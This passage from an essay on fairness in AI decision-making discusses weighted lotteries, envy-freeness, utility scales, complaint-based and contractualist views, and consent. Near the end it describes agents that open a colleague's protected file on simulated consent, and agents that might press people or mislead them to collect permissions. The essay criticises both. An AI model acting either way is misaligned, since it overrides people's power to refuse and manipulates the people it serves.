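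James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raise a more practical problem, which they call the calculation objection. If one patient will lose an arm without a medicine and another will lose a finger, nobody can say exactly how much stronger the first claim is, so nobody can set the odds. Sharadin replies that the objection would apply equally to dividing grain, because the shares also depend on how strong the claims are. He adds that the formula needs only the ratio of the claims' strengths, which we often know. For example, two people who will both die without the medicine have equally strong claims, even if we can't say how strong each one is. Where we don't know the ratio, Sharadin thinks we have trouble applying the requirements of fairness, but that this doesn't show the requirements are mistaken.

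Piller suggests that the patient who might lose an arm might deserve anything from about 75 to 98 per cent of the chances, and that we could pick a number from this range at random and then hold the lottery. This is no more cautious than choosing one number. If every number in the range is equally likely, the patient wins 86.5 per cent of the time, exactly as if we had chosen the midpoint.

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on the moral importance of randomness in algorithmic decisions, applies Broome's principle to AI. Small differences between claims matter more when such systems are used at scale. Suppose a hundred employers use the same program to choose between two candidates whose claims have strengths of 51 and 49. If the program always picks the stronger claim, the second candidate receives no offers. If each employer instead held a separate lottery weighted by the strength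 of the claims, the second candidate would receive about 49.

### Envy

Besides claims, a utility vector omits the information needed to check for envy. A division of goods is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. To check this, we need to know how each person values every share, but a utility vector contains only the value each person places on their own.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla divide some furniture that each of them values at 12 in total. Each person's own share is worth 4 to them. Ben and Carla think all three shares are equally good. Ann's opinion of the other shares could be either of these:

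| | Ann's share | Ben's share | Carla's share | Whom Ann envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 4 | 4 | 4 | nobody |
| Second case | 4 | 6 | 2 | Ben |

The utility vector is (4, 4, 4) in both cases, so every welfare function gives both the same score. Ann values her share at a third of the total, but in the second case she would rather have Ben's. The example needs a third person because if only two people divide the goods and each thinks their own share is worth at least half, neither can envy the other.

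In the second case, Ann and Ben could swap. Ann would then have 6 and Ben would still have 4, so any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition would favour the swap without measuring envy. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) gives a similar example, in which one person has a large jacket but prefers a small one, and another has a small jacket but prefers a large one. Swapping doesn't help when two flatmates both prefer the larger bedroom, because one will envy the other whoever gets it.

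A test for envy needs every user's valuation of every share, so the number of entries grows with the square of the number of users. For 1,000 users, it needs a million entries, while a utility vector has 1,000. Minimising envy alone also has a familiar defect, since giving everyone nothing eliminates envy.

Mendez and Kampik define fairness measures over a list of who receives which resource, together with facts about the recipients. In one example, six people apply for a loan, three from each of two demographic groups. Two applicants in each group have an attribute that is essential for getting a loan. Suppose the bank can make four loans, and a loan is worth the same to every applicant. There are 15 ways to choose four people, and an impartial welfare function scores them all the same. Nine of them give each group two loans. Only one of the nine also treats applicants who match on the essential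 attribute alike, and it gives the loans to the four people who have it. To find it, the bank needs to know who belongs to which group and who has the attribute.

### Units and zero points

Measuring fairness by envy has the advantage of requiring no common scale across people. Whether Ann envies Ben depends only on Ann's own valuations, and doubling all of them or adding 10 to each doesn't change whether she envies him. A welfare function combines numbers from different people, so its ranking of outcomes may change when one person's scale changes.

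Suppose an assistant has to choose a day for Ann and Ben to meet:

| Scores for (Ann, Ben) | Tuesday | Friday | Sum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | (6, 3) | (3, 5) | Tuesday, 9 to 8 | Tuesday, 18 to 15 |
| Ben's scores doubled | (6, 6) | (3, 10) | Friday, 13 to 12 | Tuesday, 36 to 30 |
| 10 added to Ann's scores | (16, 3) | (13, 5) | Tuesday, 19 to 18 | Friday, 65 to 48 |

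As with the learning agents, changing the unit doesn't affect the Nash ranking, but changing the zero point can reverse it. Changing the unit can reverse the ranking by sum, because doubling Ben's scores makes each step on his scale count twice. Changing the zero point doesn't affect that ranking, because adding 10 to Ann's scores raises both sums equally.

If the scores come only from people's choices between gambles, their unit and zero point are arbitrary. Piller compares such scores to a temperature scale, on which it makes no sense to call one thing twice as hot as another. Engineers sometimes set everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1. With two options and two people who disagree, this always produces (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a person who cares intensely counts the same as one who hardly cares.

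Bargaining theory gives the zero point a meaning. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, measure each party's gain from an arrangement against what that party would have had without cooperation. They treat the ideal agreement as the one with the largest product of gains:

benefit of the arrangement = Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

If Ann and Ben can share 12 units and would otherwise get nothing, the product of their gains is largest when each gets 6. If Ann would have 6 without an agreement and Ben would still have nothing, it is largest when Ann gets 9 and Ben gets 3. Ann gets a larger share because her fallback is better. That may be reasonable if she worked for those 6 units, but if she took them from Ben, she benefits from the theft. Whether her fallback is legitimate again depends on who has a claim to those units.

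### Gaining at someone else's expense

Even utilities measured on a common scale don't show whether one person did well because another did badly. Rowe (2019) argues in *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off at the Expense of Others* that unfairness depends on this connection between people's fates, and that inequality alone isn't sufficient grounds for a complaint.

Rowe imagines two children, Ann and Bill, who will soon go blind without treatment. Blindness has a utility of 0.65, partial sight 0.8 and full sight 1. Treatment A gives a child an even chance of full sight or blindness, for an expected utility of 0.825. Treatment B guarantees partial sight. Rowe thinks the doctor should give both children treatment A if each can be treated separately and their risks are independent. One child may end up blind and the other fully sighted, but neither child's outcome affects the other,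 and each got the treatment with the better prospects.

Now suppose that treatment A always cures exactly one child and leaves the other blind. Each child's prospects are the same as before, but giving both children treatment A now guarantees that one will do well at the other's expense. Rowe thinks this gives the doctor a reason to choose treatment B. The outcome (1, 0.65) can occur in both situations, but he thinks the blind child can complain that the other did well at their expense only in the second situation. An egalitarian who thinks any undeserved inequality is bad would regret the inequality in both.

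An objective that scores the probabilities of all the utility vectors could reflect the perfect correlation, but it would still omit what the alternatives were, which also matters to complaints. In another of Rowe's cases, Bill will have partial sight whatever the doctor does for Ann. If Ann gets treatment A, she and Bill are certain to end up unequal, but Bill can't complain because no available option would have changed his result.

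Rowe draws here on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who considers whether people could reasonably reject the principles others act on. On one interpretation of Scanlon's view, somebody can reject a principle if nobody else would have as strong a complaint against some alternative. This test compares people's complaints one at a time, so many small benefits to others can't add up to outweigh a serious loss to one person.

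A simple model shows why a fixed score for each outcome can't always represent complaints. Suppose a person's complaint about an option is how much better they would have done under their best available option, and we choose the option whose largest complaint is smallest. In the meeting example, using the original scores, Ben has a complaint of 2 about Tuesday and Ann has a complaint of 3 about Friday, so the meeting should be on Tuesday. Now suppose Monday becomes available, with scores of (0, 9). The largest complaints are then Ben's 6 about Tuesday, Ben's 4 about Friday and Ann's 6 about Monday. The meeting should now be on Friday, although the scores for Tuesday and Friday haven't changed. Scanlon's own account allows other grounds for complaint, including unfairness itself, but those would require even more information from outside the scores.

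### Consent and agreement

People may also object to how somebody made a decision, even if they have no complaint about its result. Suppose an assistant imposes a work schedule that the team would have chosen anyway. Every member fares as well as if they had agreed to it, but nobody asked the team whether the assistant should have the power to impose schedules, and it could impose a worse one next month. Levine and colleagues call it "domination" when one party simply imposes its view on others.

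Contractualism, the idea that principles for AI should come from a fair process that people with different values could all endorse, has been proposed as a way to avoid domination. In this proposal, a contract requires everyone to join freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, and to expect to do better than with their best alternative. Different kinds of AI system may need different principles because they affect different people, as a medical assistant and a self-driving car do. People don't have to rank every possible outcome on one scale before they can agree. They can agree that an assistant must not read private files without permission even if they disagree about how bad a breach of privacy is.

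Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling similarly argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI systems should follow principles that result from fair processes. They think it isn't enough for AI to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system's actions to everyone they affect. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) includes fairness and consensus among its criteria for assessing the written "constitutions" that some developers use to guide AI systems. It draws on John Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority.

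Reaching actual agreement takes time and resources, so Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI system should often simulate it. They give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has accepted an invitation to a New Year's Eve party and agreed to the noise, enforcing the rule would protect nobody. A system that took the rule's purpose into account could make an exception.

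This idea was tested on language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open the protected file of a colleague who can't be reached. In half the cases, following the usual rule was best, and in the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and poorly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods were usually right and produced less text than the negotiating models.

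"Right" here means matching the answers that Levine and colleagues wrote, based on what they thought the parties would accept. The test shows that the models can apply the theory, but no real colleague gave or refused permission. Simulated consent also leaves the decision with the agent. Protecting a file lets its owner refuse access, and an agent that opens the file because it predicts the owner would agree has taken over that power, even if the prediction is correct.

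Turning an agreement into a formula can also leave out consent. If an arrangement makes Ann worse off by 2 and Ben worse off by 3, the product of their gains is (−2) × (−3) = 6, which looks like an improvement. The formula therefore needs a separate condition that nobody loses, which contractualists derive from the requirement that everyone join freely. Levine and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the resources used to reach a decision, which makes the choice depend on the scale of Ben's scores again. Suppose simulating a negotiation raises the product from 10 to 14, but its penalty is 5 larger than the penalty for following a rule. The agent should follow the rule, because the product rises by only 4. If Ben's scores double, the product rises from 20 to 28, so the agent should simulate the negotiation.

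Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, consider how well this framework captures the insights of philosophical contractualism and suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. The change matters because a bargain reflects the parties' power, whereas people who deliberate impartially could refuse to let Ann profit from a fallback she stole.

### The welfarist reply

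Welfarists hold that how good an outcome is depends only on how well people fare in it. They can reply that claims and consent matter because of their effects. If agents are allowed to cancel each other's jobs, users will waste time guarding their work and stop trusting the system, so over many nights everyone will do worse. This is often a good argument for property and promises, but it depends on the facts. In the computing teams, interference usually went with higher total value. If that pattern continued in the long run, a welfarist who relied only on effects would have to approve of the interference.

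Another reply counts the wrong itself as a further loss of utility, which is Broome's dispersion again. If having her job cancelled without permission lowers Ann's utility by 0.5, whether or not she finds out, the theft gives (−0.5, 1) and the gift gives (0, 1), so the welfare function can now distinguish them. But somebody first had to establish that Ann hadn't agreed, decide that this wronged her and choose the 0.5.

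A finite penalty can also be outweighed. With a penalty of 0.5, an agent that maximises the total should cancel Ann's job whenever the gain to other users exceeds her loss from the job itself by more than 0.5. Broome would accept such trade-offs in principle, because he treats fairness as one good among others. As Lazenby notes, claims in Broome's theory are not side constraints, which are limits that we may not cross even for a better result. People who regard Ann's permission as a side constraint will think that no gain to other users could justify cancelling her job without it.

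Strict constraints have drawbacks, since breaking a rule sometimes benefits everyone. But when an agent is good at influencing people, making consent a condition for acting has an advantage over adding it to a score. An agent that earns points for consent has a reason to obtain as much as possible, perhaps by asking repeatedly or describing the options misleadingly. A condition removes the incentive to collect permissions for things the agent has no reason to do, though the agent may still press for the ones it needs.

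### Better records, constraints and procedures

A designer can fill some of these gaps by collecting more data. People can report how they value other people's shares, and a system can record hours worked, promises made, permissions given and options available. With these inputs, an objective can penalise envy, reward proportional shares and distinguish a gift from a theft, but it is then no longer a function of utilities alone.

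Choosing a common unit, setting a legitimate fallback and weighing a promise against a need all require judgements that more data of the same kind won't provide. The people affected may reasonably want a say in those judgements. Levine and colleagues point to existing procedures for this, including citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public deliberates and recommends a policy, and public health bodies that negotiate how much weight to give different people's welfare when resources are scarce. A developer could use the resulting weights in an ordinary welfare function, and the people affected could later ask for a review.

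Permission is different because its value depends partly on when it comes. A record that Ann objected to losing her job can help compensate her, but it can't give her back the choice. To protect that choice, the system has to block the cancellation until she answers, like the check that held back meal orders until an agent had read its messages. The designer also has to decide what happens if Ann is asleep and Ben's job is urgent. Ann could settle that in advance by telling her agent which jobs it may give up and for what.
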